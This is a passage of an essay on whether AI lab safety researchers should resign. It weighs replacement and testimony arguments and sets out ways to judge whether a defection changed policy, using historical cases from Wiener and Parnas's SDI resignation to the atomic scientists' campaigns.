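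An insider can reject the race argument and still see no point in leaving, because someone else will take the job. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, had heard this replacement argument from many safety researchers. They felt that "other, less conscientious people" would replace them if they stopped, but that they might be taking part in enormous harm if they continued (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

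To illustrate the argument, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who each do 100 units of capability work a year. If one leaves and the successor does 90, the laboratory loses 10 units out of 100,000, and hardly anyone would give up a career to make so small a difference.

But hiring a successor can reduce the work done elsewhere. Suppose the successor was doing 90 units of work at a rival laboratory, which replaces them with a newcomer who does 60. The rival loses 30 units, and the two laboratories together lose 40. The figure of 90 per cent also depends on good successors being plentiful. If 200 researchers left together, the laboratory might have to accept replacements only 60 per cent as good. It would then lose 8,000 units, or 8 per cent of its work.

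Public testimony can have a far larger effect than the vacancy a researcher leaves. Suppose the testimony could help bring about a rule that cuts the laboratory's capability work by a tenth for one year, or 10,000 units. If it makes the rule one percentage point more likely, the expected reduction is 100 units, ten times the effect of the vacancy. If it adds only a tenth of a point, the two effects are equal. The same calculation can favour staying. If staying makes a researcher two percentage points more likely to persuade the managers to make that cut, the expected reduction is 200 units.

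Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the exercise suggests that when an individual researcher decides whether to leave, the vacancy usually matters less than where people will listen to them. Rotblat left Los Alamos silently, so his departure had little effect beyond the vacancy, and the laboratory finished the bomb without him.

When a safety researcher leaves, the work lost might have reduced the danger. A successor might be nearly as good at the research but much less willing to object to a risky decision. That strengthens the case for staying. But weighing the consequences does not settle the worry about taking part in harm oneself. Wilson regretted staying because it went against everything he believed in, though he could hardly have thought that leaving would have stopped the bomb.

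### The case for leaving and the case for staying

On 8 October 2026 Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He granted that there were "real reasons to continue", chiefly that insiders had far more information and resources than the public to do some good with. He said he was not judging those who stayed. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that America must beat China, or one company another, saying that none of them was ready to build AI safely.

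That reply is strong against someone building more capable models to win, but weaker against a safety researcher who agrees that the companies are not ready and is trying to change that. Bengio already knew the companies' reasoning by January, when he told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

One of the fullest arguments for joining a lab predates his letter by eleven months. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, largely studying the risks of AI, before going to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) still put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, said that no company had an adequate plan, and warned that Anthropic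 itself might cause the disaster.

He went because he thought an AI company could do useful things that outsiders could not. It could show the rest of the industry how to test for danger, offer credible evidence of any danger it found, and support suitable regulation. All of this could help governments restrain AI. He also thought that a pause would mainly buy time for safety research, so somebody should be doing that research already. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He argued that even if it did more harm than good, a person could be right to work there as long as their own contribution was good.

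Carlsmith considered the objections to joining Anthropic. So that he could still speak freely, he had agreed with the company that he needed approval only for writing about his own work there. He accepted that Anthropic was already absorbing too many of the field's safety researchers, but decided to join even though this would add to the problem. He knew that his views might drift towards those of his colleagues, so he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with them.

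Zarkesh's experience casts some doubt on that last safeguard. Zarkesh had questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but recognised the full extent of the "motivated reasoning" only after leaving. Someone whose judgement is drifting may not notice in time to correct it. But people who leave also find new company, and Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic in the three months after leaving.

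Carlsmith also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own. A reader asked when, and quoted an earlier interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the system's intentions were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, since other companies might stop too or might dismiss the idea and carry on. This is a reasonable way to think about a pause, but it makes a company's stopping point depend on its competitors, so an employee who stays to help it stop cannot know in advance when that will be.

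Staying is useful only if somebody listens. Some staff have tried to use their position, for instance in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of AI development (Fortune, 2026). Speaking up inside can also be risky. Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the company fired them for their warnings, which OpenAI denies (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). Anthropic's decision to delay a training run may be a success for its internal critics, but outsiders cannot tell how much was due to them and how much to public pressure.

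Benton chose to leave but continue safety work. He announced that he would join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He doubted that there would be political support for limits while nobody outside the companies could see how fast they were moving. At METR, he can keep applying his expertise to the problem without depending on a company he wants to hold to account.

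Bengio's call is most convincing when addressed to people who do capability work, because their jobs involve very little of the good that Carlsmith describes. Safety researchers have a better reason to stay, but its strength depends on whether they can point to decisions they have changed, and whether they would leave if they could not.

### Money and fatalism

People also stay for reasons they would not offer as arguments, such as pay. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Because so much of the pay is in shares, an employee who argues for a costly delay may be arguing against their own financial interest. According to Nolan, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026.

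Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict and decided to accept equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate, though he also mentioned security, freedom and his family. Another Anthropic employee commented that the value of their shares had almost no effect on their judgement, and that they could not remember considering it when arguing for something commercially costly. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed in general but thought other pressures were stronger, including their social circle, a stable high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge.

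The conflict remains even for employees who plan to give the money away. One employee said that Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their holding. If the share price fell, the charities would then lose more than the donor, so a generous employee might feel the financial pressure as a moral duty.

Ellsberg's experience suggests that a sense of mission can keep someone working on the wrong problem even when money isn't the motive. He joined RAND on a salary as high as any his father had ever earned, but told his old Harvard adviser that he would gladly work there for nothing. Decades later, he still believed this had been true.

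Other insiders are fatalists. Unlike believers in the race argument, who think that staying will improve the outcome, they have stopped expecting to affect it. Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage Bengio quoted in his letter, that there was an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among his colleagues. They had accepted that the race was happening, so they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work safe. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, another former employee, described a mixture of motives, a "fear-greed complex", that had paralysed him at the company three years earlier and had since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area.

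Belfield thinks scientists give up their power too easily. Governments needed their advocacy to start the race for the bomb and their labour to finish it. Scientists have that power as a group, but each decides alone, and the replacement argument still applies to anyone who expects the others to stay. Belfield notes that several leading physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, lost the argument and went on working on the programme. Ellsberg knew of only one person who had left it in protest, his own father, who designed factories and kept his reason for leaving secret.

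## How to tell whether a departure changed policy

An insider's public testimony has an effect only if somebody acts on it. The response can reach any of five levels, and after many defections it stops before the last.

- Public attention: people hear the warning and argue about it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener got this far in 1947, when he refused to help with missile work.
- A place on the political agenda: officials or legislators take the matter up, for instance by ordering a study. Criticism of the software for American missile defence got this far in 1985, with help from the computer scientist David Parnas.
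- A formal rule: a government accepts a binding limit. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme.
- Changed practice: the people doing the work behave differently. Biologists followed the recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s, but the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared, so the rules may have had little danger to remove.
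- Lower danger: the harm itself becomes less likely or less severe. After 1969 the United States destroyed its biological weapons, so nobody could use or steal them.

The levels need not come in this order. The biologists changed their practice in 1974, before any government had made a rule.

### The counterfactual test

A policy change that follows a defection might have happened anyway. The counterfactual test therefore compares two probabilities:

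effect of the defection = probability of the change with it − probability of the change without it

Suppose a legislature is 90 per cent likely to pass a law, and an insider's resignation raises that to 95 per cent. The law passes and the insider gets the credit, but the effect was only five percentage points. Another insider raises the chance of a ban from 2 per cent to 12 per cent. The ban fails, but this insider had twice the effect of the first. The effect can also be negative, if a public attack makes officials unite against the critic.

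The probabilities of a policy change with and without the defection both need a deadline, because some defections only bring forward a change that was coming anyway. The estimate without the defection should also allow for the possibility that the insider would have stayed and argued in private, or that a colleague would have resigned instead.

### What counts as evidence

Nobody can rerun history, so the probabilities are always estimates. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera proposes weighing evidence about a single case by asking how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

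He calls timing a hoop test. An insider who changed a decision must have spoken before officials made it, so the claim fails if the insider spoke afterwards. Speaking beforehand doesn't prove the claim, since many other people probably did too.

Wording that officials copied from an insider's proposal into a rule can be a "smoking gun", especially if it includes an odd phrase or an arbitrary number that nobody else had used. Suppose a historian starts with a 20 per cent belief that an insider shaped a rule, and expects to find copied wording in 40 per cent of cases where the insider did shape it and 2 per cent where they did not. Finding it would raise the estimate to about 83 per cent, while failing to find it would lower the estimate only to about 13 per cent. Copied words show who influenced the content of the rule, but officials might have made a rule anyway, with different words.

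A private memo in which a decision-maker gives the insider's argument as the reason for a decision is also strong evidence. A public speech is weaker evidence because politicians like to quote eminent scientists in support of what they already wanted. Press coverage and the insider's own memories are usually what Van Evera calls straws in the wind, which shift the estimate only slightly. Occasionally a record, such as a full transcript of the meeting where officials decided, is complete enough to settle the question either way, which he calls doubly decisive evidence.

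Other possible causes of a policy change need to be tested in the same way. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people working on American health and transport policy, helps to identify them by describing three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when somebody can join the three, often after a crisis or a change of government, and it may close within months. A resignation's effect could therefore depend greatly on its timing. But whatever opened the window could also explain the policy change. An insider who arrives with a proposal at such a moment may have more effect on which rule officials choose than on whether they make one.

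### The defectors people forget

Looking only at well-known defectors makes defection seem more effective than it is. Suppose 100 insiders defect and five of them help change a policy. If historians remember all five but only ten of the other 95, a third of the remembered defectors succeeded, although the true rate was one in twenty. Some defectors are almost unknown. Outsiders know about Ellsberg's father, for example, only because his son became famous.

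Studying people who did not get what they wanted partly corrects for the bias toward successful critics. Wiener, Joseph Weizenbaum and Parnas all worked in or near computing, and each turned against some use of it without winning a ban. But all three were famous. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group, named an award after Wiener and gave the first two to Parnas and Weizenbaum. Less eminent critics presumably had even less effect.

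### Wiener refuses a request

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, which Triclot describes in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. During the war he developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. A scientist at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would be useful for guided missiles. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 the Atlantic Monthly published his letter as "A Scientist Rebels". After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Wiener (1947) wrote, "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". He said he would no longer publish work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

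Wiener lost military funding and some professional contacts over the refusal, but he kept his post at MIT. The refusal did not hinder the missile designers much. Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with some effort, and a publisher brought out the same research as a book in 1949. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column for the socialist paper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener had asked scientists to take responsibility for what they shared, but he had not proposed a rule that officials could adopt, so his effect on missile policy was probably close to zero.

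### Weizenbaum turns on his own program

Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements into questions. The program understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could one day treat patients. Both reactions alarmed him.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some jobs even if they can do them well. A computer can decide by calculating, but he thought choosing requires judgement that comes from living a human life. He therefore objected to replacing people in roles that depend on respect, understanding and love. He also attacked Pentagon-funded research on speech recognition because he expected governments to use it to listen in on phone calls.

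Weizenbaum kept his professorship but lost much of his standing among AI researchers. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. No government adopted the limits he wanted. The Pentagon's speech programme, begun in 1971 as a five-year project, ended on schedule in 1976, so its end is not evidence that he changed policy. The Pentagon returned to speech research in the 1980s. Weizenbaum gave later critics of AI a vocabulary, but there is little sign that he changed what anyone funded or built.

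### Parnas and the software nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, was meant to find and destroy Soviet missiles using sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit. Computers would have to tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which ones had been hit, all within about half an hour.

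The programme's office recruited nine scientists, at $1,000 a day, to advise on this computing problem. Parnas went to the first meeting and resigned on 28 June 1985. He held secret clearances, had worked on software for Navy aircraft and had no objection to weapons in general, as Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. His resignation was the first known by a scientist working for the SDI office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

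Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). The essays start from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. When continuous mathematics describes a machine, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who has tested the machine at several points can trust it in between. But one unusual combination of inputs can send a program down a path nobody has examined, and a large program has too many combinations to test them all. Computer chips avoid this problem because they consist largely of identical small circuits, which engineers can test thoroughly.

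Programmers make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. The military did this too. It flew programmers out to ships by helicopter and left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. This was impossible for SDI because nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, the enemy would choose the decoys and destroy parts of the network, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix an error.

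Parnas also considered the alternatives to testing. Mathematical proof could show that a program matched its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write a reliable specification for an unknown attack. In 2009 researchers verified the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, but even a proof of that size does not help if the specification is wrong about the enemy. Parnas trusted the AI programs of his time, which followed rules of thumb taken from human experts, even less than ordinary software.

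He claimed that nobody could have good reason to believe the software would work, telling Mohr that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". He therefore did not need to show that it would fail.

### The official reply

Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded that Parnas was "probably" right about existing programming methods. But he said SDI was a research programme whose purpose was to find better methods. He thought computer simulations could provide realistic tests.

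The rest of the panel answered more fully in December 1985, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. They judged that the necessary software could be built with technology that could exist in several years, if engineers designed the whole defence around the software. Groups of weapons would work with little central coordination, so engineers could test a small part and infer how the full system would perform.

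At a Senate hearing that month, which Gordon (1985) covered in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Parnas said his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the telephone network, which was more reliable than its individual components. Parnas replied that the network had been through years of use and had no enemy trying to make it fail. His essays argue more generally that backup parts help when failures are rare and independent, but that an attacker can cause many failures at once.

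The two sides also had different standards of success. The panel, which did not expect early defences to be nearly perfect, wanted them to stop enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would work. A system that its own builders did not fully trust might do that. Parnas's argument was strongest against Reagan's more ambitious goal, because such a system could not justify giving up nuclear weapons, which Reagan had seemed to promise.

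Parnas (1987) said in an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, that he gave up the panel fees and expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out, but did not lose them all. By then he no longer wanted any from the United States.

### What happened to the programme

Parnas did not stop SDI. In September 1987, more than two years after he resigned, the defence secretary moved its first phase towards development. In 1991 President Bush redirected the programme from countering a massive Soviet attack to countering limited strikes, and in May 1993 the Clinton administration declared the Star Wars era over. By then the government had spent $30.4 billion, according to the GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), an audit for the Senate. In *SMDC History* (2018), the Army's historian, Lang, writes that the collapse of the Soviet Union "sealed the fate" of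 Star Wars. That explanation fits the dates much better than a resignation in 1985. Parnas's argument did not permanently discredit the idea either. President Trump's Golden Dome plan revived it, and DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* quotes an American general describing the plan's initial tests as "designed to validate software".

The smaller changes that might be credited to Parnas have better explanations. The administration had begun to present SDI as a way to strengthen deterrence by January 1985, months before he resigned, so the claim that he caused this change fails the hoop test. Congress had also begun cutting the programme's budget in 1984, and from 1985 to 1993 it gave SDI an average of 29 per cent less than the administration asked for. Parnas may have made sceptical legislators more comfortable with these cuts.

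The later Brilliant Pebbles design called for thousands of small interceptors that could each operate alone. This resembles the loose coordination the panel had recommended. The GAO attributes the design to worries about the cost and vulnerability of the large orbiting carriers it replaced. In its report, the panel thanks Parnas, among others, but singles out another engineer, Victor Vyssotsky, for his insights into the software.

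Parnas has a better claim to have influenced the debate in Congress. In December 1985, the month of the Senate hearing, Congress ordered a study of whether SDI was feasible and required it to include an analysis of the software. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, put Parnas on the study's advisory panel. Its report, *SDI* (1988), credits him with summarising the critics' main arguments. The report found a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, defined as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance, the first time the system was used in a real war.

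This evidence shows that Parnas's arguments reached Congress's advisers but does not prove that he caused the study. The Pentagon's own experts had warned in 1983 that the software would be harder to produce than any before it, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had been criticising military computing since 1981 (Finn and DuPont, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, 2020). But Parnas brought the dispute into the open. John McCarthy's draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) quotes the journal Science as saying that the resignation had "brought to light" a controversy among computer scientists.

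That controversy also limited what he could achieve. Frederick Brooks, another leading software engineer, told the Senate that existing methods were good enough to build the system. According to *Speaking as scientists*, physicists found some common ground on Star Wars by appealing to natural laws, while computing experts remained divided. Legislators who wanted to continue the program could therefore find an expert to support them.

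As a rough guess, the chance that Congress would ask specifically about software might have been 50 per cent without Parnas's resignation and 70 per cent with it. That would be a substantial effect for one resignation. It made practically no difference to the chance that SDI would end.

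## Scientists organising after the atomic bomb

Parnas resigned alone, but forty years earlier hundreds of the people who had built the atomic bomb tried to change policy together. During the war they could appeal only to a few officials, in secret, and they failed. They had much more success once the bomb was public and they could lobby Congress and talk to the press.

### Secret appeals during the war

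Niels Bohr, who had talked to Rotblat about a coming arms race, also raised it when he met Roosevelt and Churchill in the summer of 1944, and urged them to seek an international agreement on the bomb. As the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) writes in *Not just Oppenheimer*, Roosevelt was interested in talking to Stalin, but Churchill vetoed the idea and said that Bohr "ought to be confined".

James Franck led the next attempt. He was a German refugee who had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War, and he was now at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists designed the reactors that made plutonium. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the laboratory's scientists heard this, Franck and six colleagues wrote a reply in about ten days.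 The colleagues included Leo Szilárd, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who did most of the drafting.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly find uranium. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb four years later. They also argued that a bigger stockpile would not make America safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was crowded into a few large cities. The remaining options they saw were an international agreement or, failing that, scattering the cities across the countryside.

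An agreement would require trust, which they thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, America could use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved. Even if an agreement was hopeless, they argued, an arms race would begin as soon as the world knew that the bomb worked, so America should delay that moment and use the time to extend its lead.

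Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was away, so he left it with an assistant. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Four days later Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence told the Interim Committee that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. But the committee had asked them only about the effect on Japan, as von Hippel points out, and Franck's main argument was about the effect on the Soviet Union. It is uncertain whether Stimson saw the report.

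Szilárd tried to reach Truman directly with a petition, which at first opposed any use of the bomb and which he softened over several drafts. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 others at Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The signers included senior physicists, biologists and research assistants, but only two of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, Szilárd and J. J. Nickson.

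Another 67 people signed a version of the petition at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, before the military stopped it from circulating. Officers there objected that it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Nobody collected signatures at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had meant to, but Oppenheimer, who had advised the government to use the bomb a month earlier, persuaded him that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that sort of pressure.

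General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilárd to Compton, then Colonel Kenneth Nichols, then Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

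Delivering the petition sooner might not have changed much. In his 2025 book on Truman, Wellerstein argues that the president hardly made a decision about the bomb, because the project was already heading towards the bomb's use and he let it continue. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review of the book, adds that Truman probably believed Hiroshima was a military base. The petition would not have corrected him, since it did not mention that the target was a city. Its condition was also fairly easy to meet. The Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. The terms were less detailed than Szilárd wanted, because they left out the emperor's future, but an official could have argued that Japan had had its chance.

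The signers took a risk by signing. Someone later sorted them into two lists, "Important" and "Not Important", and noted when many of them had left the project, probably so that officials could retaliate. Most never worked on weapons again, some because they could not get a security clearance and others because they did not want to.

### The fight over the first atomic law

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The War Department had a bill ready, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. The bill would have created a commission with sweeping powers over nuclear research, and military officers could have held its two top executive posts. Many scientists feared that even university physics would come under military secrecy. May allowed only one day of hearings in the House, where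 Groves testified in favour of the bill.

The bill divided the scientists by rank. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter asking Congress to pass it quickly, though TIME called Oppenheimer's support half-hearted. The younger scientists had formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere, and sent representatives to Washington to oppose the bill. The Chicago group got help from a law professor, Edward Levi. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, and that May's committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul the bill.

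May gave the scientists a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilárd testified that the bill's restrictions would drive young scientists out of the field. In November the local associations set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later renamed the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office in Washington and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and one of the two large trade union federations among the groups that backed the scientists. Few members of Congress had ever met a nuclear physicist, and many were eager to.

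Truman withdrew his support from the bill before the end of the year. The Senate formed a special committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser, and the senators spent weeks learning how atomic energy worked. McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, Groves opposed it because he thought it weak on security and wanted the armed forces to keep the bombs. Congress passed an amended version in July 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

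### What the scientists won and lost

The Act took the whole atomic programme away from the Army. From January 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time members, owned the bombs, all the material that could fuel them, and the factories. The Commission also had to support independent research, including work at universities.

The armed forces kept more influence than the scientists had wanted. The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required a serving officer to run the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons division. A Military Liaison Committee could see all the Commission's weapons-related work and raise objections with the Secretary of War or the Navy, who could take them to the president. The president could also order the Commission to hand bombs over to the armed forces.

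The scientists largely lost the argument over secrecy. The Act defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power, unless the Commission chose to release it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because it was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, without an official having to classify it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The FBI had to investigate everyone the Commission hired, and the Act barred exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. McMahon's first draft had put much more emphasis on openness, but the senators tightened the bill after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had infiltrated atomic research.

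Civilian custody of the bombs did not last either. The military were shocked when Truman gave the weapons to the Commission, and they repeatedly tried to get them back (Wellerstein, 2025). Truman let them have a small number during the Korean War. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards they held nearly the whole stockpile, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but they still needed the president's authority to use it.

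The scientists can reasonably take credit for delaying the May-Johnson bill. In early October the bill had the support of the president, the Army, the committee chairman and the most famous physicists in the country, and it had no organised opposition. The scientists' protests came before May reopened his hearings and before Truman changed his mind, and it is hard to see why else May would have given up his plan for a one-day hearing.

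It is less clear that the scientists were necessary for civilian control. Wellerstein argues that Truman was so disturbed by the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that he wanted the bomb under his own authority from then on. His aide John Snyder had listed the bill's faults, and several legislators also disliked the bill. Historians of science may have given the scientists too much credit. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, that his discipline is biased towards putting scientists at the centre of the story. FAS calls the federation "instrumental" in its own account, *Our History*.

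Without the campaign, the May-Johnson bill would probably have passed by Christmas, and Truman might then have had to win civilian control through appointments and later amendments. The campaign perhaps raised the chance of a law that gave civilians as much control as the one he signed from 40 to 75 per cent. That would be a far larger effect than Parnas had, though it took hundreds of people. The campaign may even have reduced the danger a little. Wellerstein thinks that keeping the bombs away from the generals in those first years helped prevent their use, and the Act made it easier for Truman to keep them away.

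The federation could not repeat its success. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, but most of them had gone back to research and teaching, and the public had lost interest. After Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950, the FBI closely watched scientists who favoured arms control, and the federation declined until a new president revived it in 1970.

### Why international control failed

Most of the scientists cared more about an international agreement than about American law, and at first they had reason to be hopeful. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the negotiations of 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support. Two conditions that help, according to an extract in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, were both present in 1946: a spectacularly disruptive technology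 and a sense of crisis in world affairs.

In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, to work out how international control of atomic energy could operate. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them and wrote much of their report. They rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have to prove that a government meant to misuse a plant it was entitled to run. The committee that endorsed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) wrote that such an arrangement "offers little hope" of security.

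The consultants proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving safer research to individual nations. Any nationally run enrichment plant would then be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. If a country seized the authority's plants on its territory, other countries would know at once and have time to respond before it could build many bombs. The United States would have to give up its secrets in stages. This would end its monopoly sooner, but the consultants thought the monopoly was bound to end anyway.

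Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that all countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before controls were set up. In July the Americans exploded two more bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

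Historians disagree about how much of this was Baruch's fault. Ross lists his appointment among Truman's missteps, and the veto clause gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. A second explanation is that American policy in general was to blame. According to the History News Network, the scientists campaigned for international control, while the government wanted a version that rested on an American monopoly. Others, such as David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, emphasise that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. He had started a programme in 1943 and gave it the highest priority after Hiroshima.

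Stalin's determination seems the most important cause. Even the consultants' original plan would have put foreign managers in charge of mines and factories inside the Soviet Union, which he was very unlikely to allow. A gentler negotiator might have kept the talks going longer. It is harder to know whether Franck was right that a demonstration would preserve trust. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, and a successful demonstration would have shown him, as Hiroshima did, that it worked.

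### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise the Commission on scientific questions. Oppenheimer became its chairman. The scientists now had an official way to advise against a weapon before anyone built it, and they did so in October 1949.

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and Teller, Lawrence and others were pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen nuclei and can be about a thousand times as powerful. The eight committee members who attended the meeting all advised against a crash programme. They objected that nobody yet had a working design and that the effort would use up reactor time needed for ordinary atomic bombs, but their main objection was moral. Six of them wrote that the weapon "might become a weapon of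 genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned it too, but wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

Truman overruled them in January 1950. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb* attributes his decision to domestic politics and the fear that the Soviet Union would get the weapon first. The committee had answered that fear by arguing that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The argument was reasonable militarily, but it didn't help Truman with opponents who would accuse him of letting the Soviet Union win.

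American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen any American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on either way. The committee's advice might have delayed the American bomb, first tested in November 1952. But the members could not have known what Sakharov knew, and Fermi and Rabi's pledge would at least have tested Soviet intentions.

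Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser after losing the argument, so he was a dissenter rather than a defector. The Commission still suspended his security clearance in December 1953, citing his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a month of hearings, a three-man board voted two to one against restoring it. The Commission agreed in June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, and said it did not object to his views on the bomb. But Teller, his chief opponent on the hydrogen bomb, had testified against him, and other advisers could see that an unpopular recommendation might lead to similar treatment.

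### Rotblat's slower route

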